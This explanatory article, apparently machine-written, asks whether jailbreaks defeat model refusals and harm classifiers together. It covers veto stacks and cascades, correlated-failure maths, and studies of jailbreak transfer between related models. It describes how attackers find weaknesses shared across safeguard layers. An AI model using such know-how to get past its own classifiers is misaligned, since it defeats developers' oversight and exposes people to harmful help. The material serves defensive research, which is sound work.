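# Do model refusals and harm classifiers fail under the same jailbreaks?

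## How refusals and harm classifiers are layered

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn things from their training text that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. To guard against such misuse, the companies that offer these models train them to decline harmful requests (*model refusal*) and run separate programs that score text for harm and can block it (*harm classifiers*). All the protective layers inside and around a deployed model make up its *safeguard stack*.

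A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has banned recipes for mustard. The model refuses a user who asks for one directly. Another user asks for a short story in which an old cook teaches her niece the trade, and the model writes dialogue that contains the ingredients and quantities. The second request is a jailbreak because it gets the banned information without resembling the requests the model was trained to decline. If the same approach works for most other sauces on the banned list, it is a *universal jailbreak*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses that term for a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Developers worry most about universal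 jailbreaks because anyone with a serious project has more than one question.

### One request, from prompt to reply

An *input classifier*, which reads only the prompt, checks the mustard story first. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds one from a "constitution", a list of principles that defines allowed and disallowed classes of content (the company's example permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas). With Claude's help, the developers generate many prompts and replies in every class, translate them into other languages and rework them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifiers on this synthetic data and on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, which is meant to keep the classifiers from blocking too much. If a prompt scores too high, the system blocks it before the guarded model generates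 any text. Some classifiers, called *guard models*, are themselves full language models. In one set-up that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a retrained Claude Haiku 3.5 checked the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The guarded model then reads the whole conversation, along with any standing instructions from the developer, and writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A refusal is one of the replies it may write, not a separate step. Developers make refusals more likely through post-training, the stage after the initial learning from raw text in which they shape how the model behaves towards users. Unlike a classifier, the model can also help with only the safe part of a request or keep to generalities. Post-training also rewards the model for being helpful, so it has two jobs where a classifier has one. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, trace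 the whole problem of jailbreaks to this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

If the model does write the story, the system can still check the reply. An *output classifier* reads only the reply. An *exchange classifier* reads the reply together with its prompt, which matters when a reply looks innocent on its own. Both can work before the reply is finished. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its safety policy, describes a design from October 2024 in which the classifier updates its score as new tokens appear, so that the system can cut a reply off in the middle. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes in the guarded model's internal activations instead of text. These are the numbers the model computes on the way to each token, and since it computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

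If every layer lets the story pass, the user gets the recipe. The October 2024 plan also includes slower classifiers that review replies in more depth, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. These may keep the next person from getting the recipe, but they cannot take back an answer already given.

Engineers can connect the layers in two ways. In a *veto stack*, any layer can block, so a harmful answer gets out only if every layer misses it. In a *cascade*, a later layer checks only what an earlier one flagged, so an attack that gets past the first classifier never reaches the second, even if the second would have caught it. Deployed systems combine the two. Either the model's refusal or the classifier system can block a harmful answer, while within the classifier system, a first stage that uses little compute may select what a more compute-intensive second stage checks.

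### Thresholds and the limit on false refusals

A classifier gives each text a score, and developers choose the threshold above which it is blocked. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also causes more *false refusals*, in which the classifier blocks a harmless request. Developers often set the threshold by first deciding how many false refusals to accept. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

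The limit is that tight because nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic's first deployable classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 3,800 more of them. The increase was not statistically significant in the company's sample of 5,000 conversations, but Cunningham and colleagues still count it among the things that made the system hard to deploy. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

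A layer refuses a prompt when its score *s* is above a threshold *t*. The false-refusal rate is P(*s* > *t* | harmless), and the *miss rate*, the share of harmful attempts that the layer lets through, is P(*s* ≤ *t* | harmful). Both rates depend on *t*, so once the developer fixes the false-refusal rate, the miss rate is fixed too. How high the miss rate is depends on how far the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, even a classifier with an AUROC of 0.93 catches only about 41% of harmful prompts at a false-refusal limit of 1%, and about 16% at a limit of 0.1%.

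Attacks on the classifier make this worse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built an activation probe with the same AUROC of 0.93 on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and set it to block 1% of ordinary instructions. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range the probe gives to harmless prompts. Vicuna is weakly protected and very different from the commercial systems of 2026, so the zero should not be applied to them, but the mechanism carries over well enough. An attacker only needs to get a prompt's score below a threshold that the developer has already had to set high, even if the prompt still looks harmful to a person.

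A threshold's false-refusal rate also holds only for the traffic on which the developer set it. The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare, with thresholds tuned on WildChat, refused fewer production queries than expected, between 0.036% and 0.073%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the opposite when they combined seven safeguards. They set every adjustable threshold to flag that same 1% of ordinary instructions, but the stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts that resemble harmful ones. False refusals also add up when any layer can block a request. If two layers each block a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block 0.2%, so each added layer pushes the developer to set every layer's threshold to allow fewer false refusals.

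A developer can flag more exchanges by using a cascade or by accepting more false refusals. A cascade allows a looser first threshold because the first stage escalates the exchanges it flags instead of refusing them. On Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, over a hundred times the share that the system finally refused. Anthropic accepted more false refusals for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by deliberately tuning the classifiers to be stricter than it would have liked. According to the news story *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous* (2026), the company put false alarms at under 5% of test sessions. A session can hold many queries, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, but it shows how far a company may raise its limit on false refusals when it thinks the stakes have risen.

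### What counts as a successful attack

Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful answer from the whole system, with every layer in place. A miss rate describes only one layer.

A success rate means little without the number of tries and how they were counted. Luo and Han point out that some studies average over all attempts, while others count a harmful question as answered if any one of several attempts works. They put 100 harmful questions to Vicuna in plain words, with no jailbreak. With five tries per question, the model answered 58% of them at least once, and with 80 tries it answered 98%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5% to 9%. The success rate also depends on what the grader accepts as a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues score each reply against a checklist of details and call it harmful if it earns at least half the points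 that a model without safeguards would earn.

Test results also depend on the attacker. A fixed set of old jailbreaks measures how a system does against attackers who don't adapt. An *adaptive attacker* adjusts the attack to the defence in place. In the mustard case, an adaptive attacker would notice that the story breaks off whenever the cook reaches for the jar, and would keep rewriting it until the story continued. Defences that did well against a fixed set have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers, so Alotaibi and Ahmed assume an adversary who knows which defence it faces.

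### The systems in use and the argument behind them

Both Anthropic and OpenAI run stacks of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons. After the evaluations described in its *System card* (2025), Anthropic released the model under "ASL-3" safeguards, its name for a stricter set of protections that includes classifiers. The system from *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5 has classifiers for banned subjects and for jailbreak attempts.

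OpenAI has used a two-tier filter for biology, in which a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology at all. For GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more broadly when a user has been marked as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers model-level and system-level protections that the forum's members use or study.

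The standard reason for using both layers is *defence in depth*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required a series of layers, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the requirement no longer applies in that form, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to classifier guards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers.

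The policy relies on later layers catching what earlier ones missed. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma and colleagues (2024) recommend stacking several guardrails and combining them with defences inside the model because, they argue, the mistakes of different techniques are "likely to be uncorrelated". They borrow the Swiss cheese model from aviation and chemical plant safety, in which each layer of defence is a slice with holes and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

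It is reasonable to expect refusals and classifiers to fail under different jailbreaks. A refusal is a learned behavior in a model that is also trained to be helpful, while a classifier is a separate program with a single task. An output classifier also doesn't see the prompt that persuaded the model to comply. But Alotaibi and Ahmed object that advocates of stacking infer that the layers make different mistakes because their mechanisms look different, without measuring whether the mistakes differ. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue about AI alignment methods in general, because layers that fail together protect little better than a single layer.

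The developers' headline figures only partly show whether the same jailbreaks defeat both refusals and classifiers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure does not show how many of the remaining 8.5% a classifier would stop. In Anthropic's test of its first classifiers, 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. Anthropic interprets this as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise get past Claude's own training, which leaves about 5% of those attacks defeating both layers.

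Some of those prompts targeted the classifiers, but the set was fixed, so nobody revised a prompt after seeing it blocked. Against an attacker who does, one in twenty may be far too optimistic. The value of the second layer depends on the conditional probability that the classifier fails given that the model's refusal has failed.

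## What independent failure would buy, and what correlation takes away

If refusals and classifiers failed independently, that conditional probability would equal the classifier's overall miss rate, and the joint miss rate of a veto stack would be the product of the two layers' miss rates. For example, if refusals missed 30% of harmful attempts and the classifier missed 5%, 1.5% of harmful attempts would get past both.

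Each further layer multiplies the miss rate again. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this arithmetic to user messages that try to override a system's instructions. The model refuses 60% of them, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. They chose these rates for illustration and warn that the product rule assumes independence. They still think it is the right place to start, because it shows which attacks only one layer can stop. For example, if the malicious instruction is in a document that the system looks up, it never passes through the input classifier. Adding that classifier lowers the attack's success rate in their calculation only from 80% to 76%.

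Multiplying the layers' miss rates makes three mediocre layers look like one good one, but only if they fail independently. Otherwise, the three together could let through as much as 30% of attacks, which is the miss rate of the best layer.

### The joint miss rate

Let *M*₁ be 1 if the first layer misses an attempt and 0 if it catches it, and define *M*₂ the same way for the second layer. The averages of *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *M*₁*M*₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is P(both miss) − *p*₁*p*₂. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)). The failure correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives

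P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is what correlation adds. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, the identity is exact when both layers evaluate the same input. It may not hold in a deployed stack if one layer rewrites or adds to the prompt before the next layer receives it.

With miss rates of 30% for refusals and 5% for the classifier, the square root is about 0.1. A φ of 0.3 therefore adds 3 percentage points, raising the joint miss rate from 1.5% to about 4.5%. The classifier alone lets through 5%, so refusals stop only about a tenth of what it misses, compared with 70% under independence. The classifier is the stronger layer, and correlation reduces its contribution much less, from 95% of what refusals miss to about 85%.

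A φ of 0.3 sounds mild, but it is close to the maximum for this pair. The two layers can't both miss more than 5% of attempts, because the classifier misses only 5% in total. Putting that limit into the formula, with *p*₂ as the smaller miss rate, gives the highest possible value:

φ(max) = √(*p*₂(1−*p*₁) / (*p*₁(1−*p*₂))).

Here the maximum φ is 0.35. At that value, every attempt that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusals, so the refusals add no protection. The maximum reaches 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, because only then can the layers miss exactly the same attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing φ between pairs of layers with different miss rates without first normalising it.

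They also stress that a correlated layer is still worth having if it blocks any attacks the other layer misses. In this example, adding the classifier to existing refusals cuts successful attacks by 25.5 percentage points at a φ of 0.3, compared with 28.5 under independence, and installing it has little downside. But it would be a mistake to multiply 30% by 5% and report a residual risk of 1.5%, because the true figure at that φ is 4.5%.

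The 86% and 4.4% from Anthropic's test of its first classifiers are not enough to work out φ, because φ also depends on how often the classifier blocks the 14% of prompts that the model refused by itself.

### Difficulty alone makes layers fail together

Two layers that share no code, training data or designers can still fail together, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. Suppose a tenth of all attempts are hard, and each layer misses half of the hard attempts and 1% of the rest. Within each group the layers fail independently, so once we know an attempt is hard, a miss by one layer gives no information about whether the other will miss it too.

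Each layer misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9% of attempts. If the layers failed independently, both would miss 5.9% squared, or 0.35%, of attempts. The true joint miss rate is 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (50%)², or 2.5%, which is seven times as high and corresponds to a φ of 0.39. The layers are correlated overall because a miss by one is evidence that the attempt was hard. When one layer misses an attempt, there is an 85% chance that the attempt came from the hard tenth and a 43% chance that the other layer misses it too, compared with 5.9% for all attempts.

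Engineers worked out the general result for ordinary software four decades ago. They hoped to make programs more reliable through *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again now that language models make extra versions cheap. N-version programming and the safeguard stack both rest on the hope that separately built parts will make different mistakes.

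Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define the difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from independent draws from that population, they both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is again the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the example above it is 0.0216, or nearly all of the joint miss rate. Because this term depends on the spread of difficulty rather than on how often programs fail, even very reliable programs can be far from independent, as Eckhardt and Lee show. In one of their cases, every program handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly,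 no input defeats more than a tenth of the programmers, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If such programs failed independently, five of them, voting, would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

A veto stack is closer to a reactor protection system with two separate channels, either of which can shut the plant down, than to an N-version system, which usually votes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses this kind of reactor system as its standard case. It gives a small invented example with five kinds of demand, one of which makes up 99% of the total and never causes a failure. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands and two programs fail together on 0.37%, more than a hundred times the 0.003% expected if they failed independently. The second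 channel therefore removes little more than a third of the failures.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs someone might draw. As they acknowledge, a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. A developer has one particular classifier in front of one particular model, so the theorem gives a reason to expect correlation but not a value for it. Difficulty does account for much of the correlation Alotaibi and Ahmed measured between safeguards on Vicuna.

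There is also a way around the theorem. Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let each program come from its own way of working. One team might have to use a different programming language or test its code differently, as Airbus required for the flight control software of its A320. Each method *A* and *B* then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

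P(both fail) = E[θ*A*]E[θ*B*] + Cov(θ*A*, θ*B*).

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

As in the earlier example, each layer misses 1% of ordinary attempts and half of the tenth that are hard for it, or 5.9% overall. But now the attempts that are hard for one layer may differ from those that are hard for the other.

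| Share of each layer's hard attempts that are also hard for the other | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.11% |
| A tenth | 0 | 0.35% |
| Half | 0.17 | 1.3% |
| All | 0.39 | 2.5% |

The joint miss rate varies by a factor of 23, even though each layer's own miss rate stays the same. Refusals and output classifiers plausibly belong in the upper rows, since a classifier that reads only the reply may easily catch the mustard story that gets past the model. But building the two layers differently isn't enough by itself, because even at half overlap the joint miss rate is almost four times the independent one.

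### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment on the question appeared a year after Eckhardt and Lee's theorem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that uses simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the mistakes the programs had in common.

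Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

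About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the mistakes had not spread within one classroom. In a questionnaire, the students also mostly agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect if difficulty causes the correlation.

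The 180-degree mistake also shows that φ can be modest even when one program shares all of another's failures. It made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed on all 37 of those. For these failures φ is only about 0.40, yet the first program offers no protection against the second one's mistake.

Opponents of N-version programming often cited the experiment as a reason not to use it, but Littlewood and colleagues argue that this reading is incomplete. Knight and Leveson also checked every possible group of three programs under majority voting. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A pair in which either program can raise the alarm, as in a veto stack, fails only when both programs fail. The published counts imply that two programs picked at random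 both failed on an average of 13 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program and about 0.4 expected if failures were independent. Adding the second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54, while independence would have cut them by a factor of nearly 2,000.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process instead of the disciplined method. They said that 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

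In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults in the code, not failures on the same input. Programs with different faults can fail together, as many of the 27 programs in their experiment did. They found no sign in the published papers that UCLA had tested for independence. They also compared program quality. The average program in one earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27% of inputs, against 0.07% in theirs, although they conceded that UCLA may have picked difficult inputs. Finally, they cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which included one of the critics on its team and reached the same conclusion about independence.

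Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence, because their critics had no measurements showing independent failure. But the critics may have been right that a stricter process would lower the correlation, which nobody had tested properly at the time. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set, and wrote that N-version programming might still reach the required reliability with more versions.

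### In a cascade, correlation helps

So far, an attack has had to get past both layers. In a cascade, a miss by either stage is enough. The miss rate of the cascade is therefore *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both miss), where *p*₂ is the share of all harmful attempts that the second stage would miss if it saw them all. A higher joint miss rate now lowers the total. With two stages that each miss 10%:

| φ | Veto stack lets through | Cascade lets through |
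|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When both stages miss the same attempt, their misses count as one missed attempt instead of two, so correlation lowers the second column by as much as it raises the first.

A cascade blocks a request only when both stages flag it, so it catches less harmful traffic than a veto stack but also blocks fewer harmless requests. If one stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and the other 1%, and their errors are independent, a cascade blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and a veto stack blocks nearly 6%.

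A looser threshold at the first stage, like the one Anthropic gave its probe, recovers most of the lost protection. If the first stage misses 1% of harmful attempts and the second misses 10%, the cascade lets through between 10% and 11%, however correlated their misses are.

When refusals are combined with a cascade, both effects apply. Suppose refusals miss 30% of attempts and fail independently of a cascade whose two stages each miss 10%. The whole stack then lets through 5.7% of attempts if the two stages are uncorrelated, and 4.35% if their φ is 0.5. A designer would therefore want the two stages to agree about what is harmful, and the refusals to miss different attempts from the cascade.

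### An attacker who searches

All of these rates are averages over some set of attempts, but attackers choose their own attempts. In the first difficulty example, the two layers jointly miss 2.5% of all attempts but 25% of those that are hard to catch. If every try is a fresh draw, an attacker who picks attempts at random needs 40 tries on average to get through, while one who has worked out what makes an attempt hard to catch needs four. When the layers have entirely separate hard tenths, the random attacker needs more than 900 tries. An attacker who targets one layer's weak spot still needs 200, because the other layer catches 99% of those attempts. Separating the weak spots therefore helps more against an attacker who searches for them than the average rates suggest.

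An average success rate can also hide a universal jailbreak. Two stacks could each let through 0.35% of the attempts in a large test set. In the first, every attempt has the same 0.35% chance of success, so an attacker with twenty questions has to succeed separately on each one. In the second, a single style of prompting makes up about one in 290 of the test attempts and always works, while everything else always fails. An attacker who finds that style can use it for all twenty questions.

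More testing helps only if the test attempts resemble the real ones. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a protection system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure before testers can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. For one in ten thousand, it must handle 46,000. Running that many tests already strains a testing budget, and the targets for life-critical software are far stricter. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for those targets, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. An attacker may also study the test results and change behaviour, a problem that engineers don't face from the reactor when they test its protection system.

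The value of φ also holds only for a given set of attempts. Once an attacker has a jailbreak that gets past the refusals every time, the refusals' miss rate on that attacker's prompts is 100%. φ is then undefined, because the refusals' result no longer varies, and the only protection left is whatever the classifier catches among those prompts. The classifier's average miss rate on other attacks may be a poor guide to how many of them it will catch. The attacker can do better still by looking for a weakness that both layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed draw on older research into combined classifiers, which found that an attacker who targets a property shared by all the members can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one.

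## Causes of failure that models and classifiers share

Refusals and classifiers fail together partly because some jailbreak attempts are harder to catch than others. Another reason is that developers often build both layers from related language models and train them to enforce the same rules.

### A common origin

The classifiers in Anthropic's published systems are closely related to the models they guard. To check Claude Opus 4, Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 (trained it further on one narrow task), a smaller model from the same family. A later version used an internal model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 for the first stage of its cascade and Haiku 4.5 itself for the second. Claude also helped write the synthetic examples used to train the classifiers.

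A chat model and a guard model fine-tuned from the same original model may fail under the same jailbreaks if those jailbreaks exploit a weakness that fine-tuning leaves in place. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks made on a public model work better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks made on unrelated models do. But all of those models still wrote answers, whereas a guard model is fine-tuned to give a verdict. A prompt that gets a chat model to start complying may not affect a model that only outputs a score. Guard models could plausibly inherit weaknesses from the original model, but this result doesn't show that they do.

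Activation probes are the most closely tied to the guarded model, because its activations are their only input. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied how jailbreaks change those activations. A correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also weakened classes with quite different content, which suggests that many jailbreaks work through a common mechanism. In most of the models they examined, jailbreaks also suppressed the internal signal that marks a request as harmful. A probe that relies on this signal would fail when the refusal does. That may be why the probe on Vicuna blocked none of the attacked prompts, although Alotaibi and Ahmed also set up the attack in that test to discard any prompt the probe would have flagged.

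Alotaibi and Ahmed extend the argument to other safeguards. Apart from the two probes, the trained safeguards in their stack shared no training data, but they all protected the same model. A model's safety behavior is concentrated in the first few tokens of its reply, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that a prompt that pushes the model past those tokens is also more likely to mislead the safeguards around it. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the safeguards also faced the same test requests, attack objective and grader, any of which could make failures coincide.

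Two layers of defense derived from the same model don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues' probes and fine-tuned classifiers seem to pick up different signals, even though both derive from Claude.

Training labels can also spread errors. If a developer uses an existing classifier to label the training examples for a new one, the new classifier learns the old one's errors. If the same labels also guide the guarded model's refusal training, the model and the new classifier will miss the same kinds of harmful requests, even if they are built on different companies' models.

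### Similar representations

Unrelated models may process text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests whether models that do so fall to the same jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, in a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model. For each prompt, they then found its "neighbours", the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations. The similarity score for two models is the number of neighbour pairs that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one, so models with identical neighbour pairs would score 1. The prompts were harmless so that refusals would not affect the score.

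The study covered 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful they were. A jailbreak's strength against a model was its average grade, and the jailbreak counted as a success if the best of the ten replies scored above 0.5.

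For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues computed an AUROC, here the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded against the second model had been stronger against the first than one that failed against the second. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In a talk on this work, Angell (2026) said that the overall correlation was loose and that the jailbreaks' success rates were often quite low. The AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks succeed, because it depends on which ones succeed, not how many.

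To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers made models more similar by training three "students" to each imitate a "teacher" from another family on 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in each student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 between Gemma-2 27B and its student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong against a student then succeeded more often against its teacher, although the students had never trained on a teacher's answer to a harmful request. Attacks optimised against the trained students also transferred better. According to Angell's talk, the improvement was marginal for the smallest models and around 50% or more for larger ones.

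The teachers did not change during this experiment, so for the fixed set of jailbreaks, the higher rate can only come from a change in which ones worked on the students. In the talk, Angell gave the example of a role-play jailbreak that scored almost 0.9 on average against a Qwen student, while the Llama teacher tended to refuse it. After the student was trained to imitate harmless replies, it tended to refuse the jailbreak too. Jailbreaks like this one drop out of the set that is strong against the student, which raises the teacher's average over the rest and leaves the student failing on jailbreaks that also tend to work on the teacher.

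This is worrying for safeguard stacks because a classifier's synthetic training examples may come from the same family as the model it guards. But the effect may be weaker for a classifier, since it learns to label that text rather than imitate it.

Angell and colleagues conclude that better safety training inside the model can't fix the problem, and they recommend external classifiers such as Anthropic's. They argue that a separate classifier doesn't have to trade helpfulness against harm, can check replies after the model writes them, and can be updated without changing the model. These advantages are real, but the recommended classifiers are language models too. If jailbreaks exploit flaws in how language models represent text, a classifier built from a smaller model in the same family as the one it guards should share many of those flaws. In Angell and colleagues' data, models from the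 same family tended to be more similar than models from different families.

A listener at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things. Angell agreed that one could construct such a case. The objection favours classifiers because a guard model may well be one. It can represent a prompt much as the guarded model does and still flag it, because it was trained to produce a different output from that representation.

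*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this objection some support. It concerns jailbreaks that append an optimised string of text to a request. These strings transferred better the more strongly they pushed the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal, while similarity in meaning between prompts predicted transfer only weakly. A guard model that outputs verdicts has no refusal to suppress, so an attack that works by suppressing refusals may not change its verdict.

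Using a classifier from an unrelated model family would probably reduce shared failures somewhat, but the same text can still defeat dissimilar models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, which different models receive in a common form, from attacks that directly alter a model's internal representations. The internal attacks jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed on others, while attacks on the input can transfer between models. People using a commercial chatbot can't reach its internals, so they have to attack through the input.

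Models of different sizes also share some failures. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and tested them on six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates depended heavily on the models and the jailbreak method. But many jailbreaks led a small model to write something unsafe in at least a few of 20 tries, while harmless prompts almost never did.

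Cai and colleagues turned this into a defence. A small model drafts 20 responses to each prompt, and the guard model Llama Guard 2 checks them before the large model answers. With the better of two small models, this cut the miss rate by an average of 32% compared with a guard that reads only the prompt. The cut was 57% for jailbreaks that use an optimised string of text, but under 8% for more fluent ones.

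Correlated failure helps the defender here because the small model's failure reveals the jailbreak. But both models generate text, so we can't infer from this result how often a model and a classifier fail together. Cai and colleagues also used Llama Guard 2 to classify replies as unsafe when they measured transfer. The transfer rates therefore exclude any harm it can't recognise, and that harm would also get through the defence.

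### The same mistakes on ordinary questions

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to questions unrelated to safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, also cites earlier measurements of correlated errors across vendors.

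However, the 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once. A safeguard has only one way to miss an attack, so two safeguards that both miss it always make the same error. The protection a stack adds depends on how often both layers miss the same attack.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a language model acting as a judge gives higher grades to models that resemble it. If this bias extends to judgements of harm, a guard model would be too lenient towards replies from its own model family, which are the replies that Anthropic's classifiers check. But the judges in that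 study graded answers for correctness, and fine-tuning a guard model for a single task might remove the bias.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much errors overlap. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites three judges with accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same material. All three might be wrong about the same sixth of the cases, which would make two of them redundant, or each might be wrong about a different sixth.

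### Harm that the rules leave out

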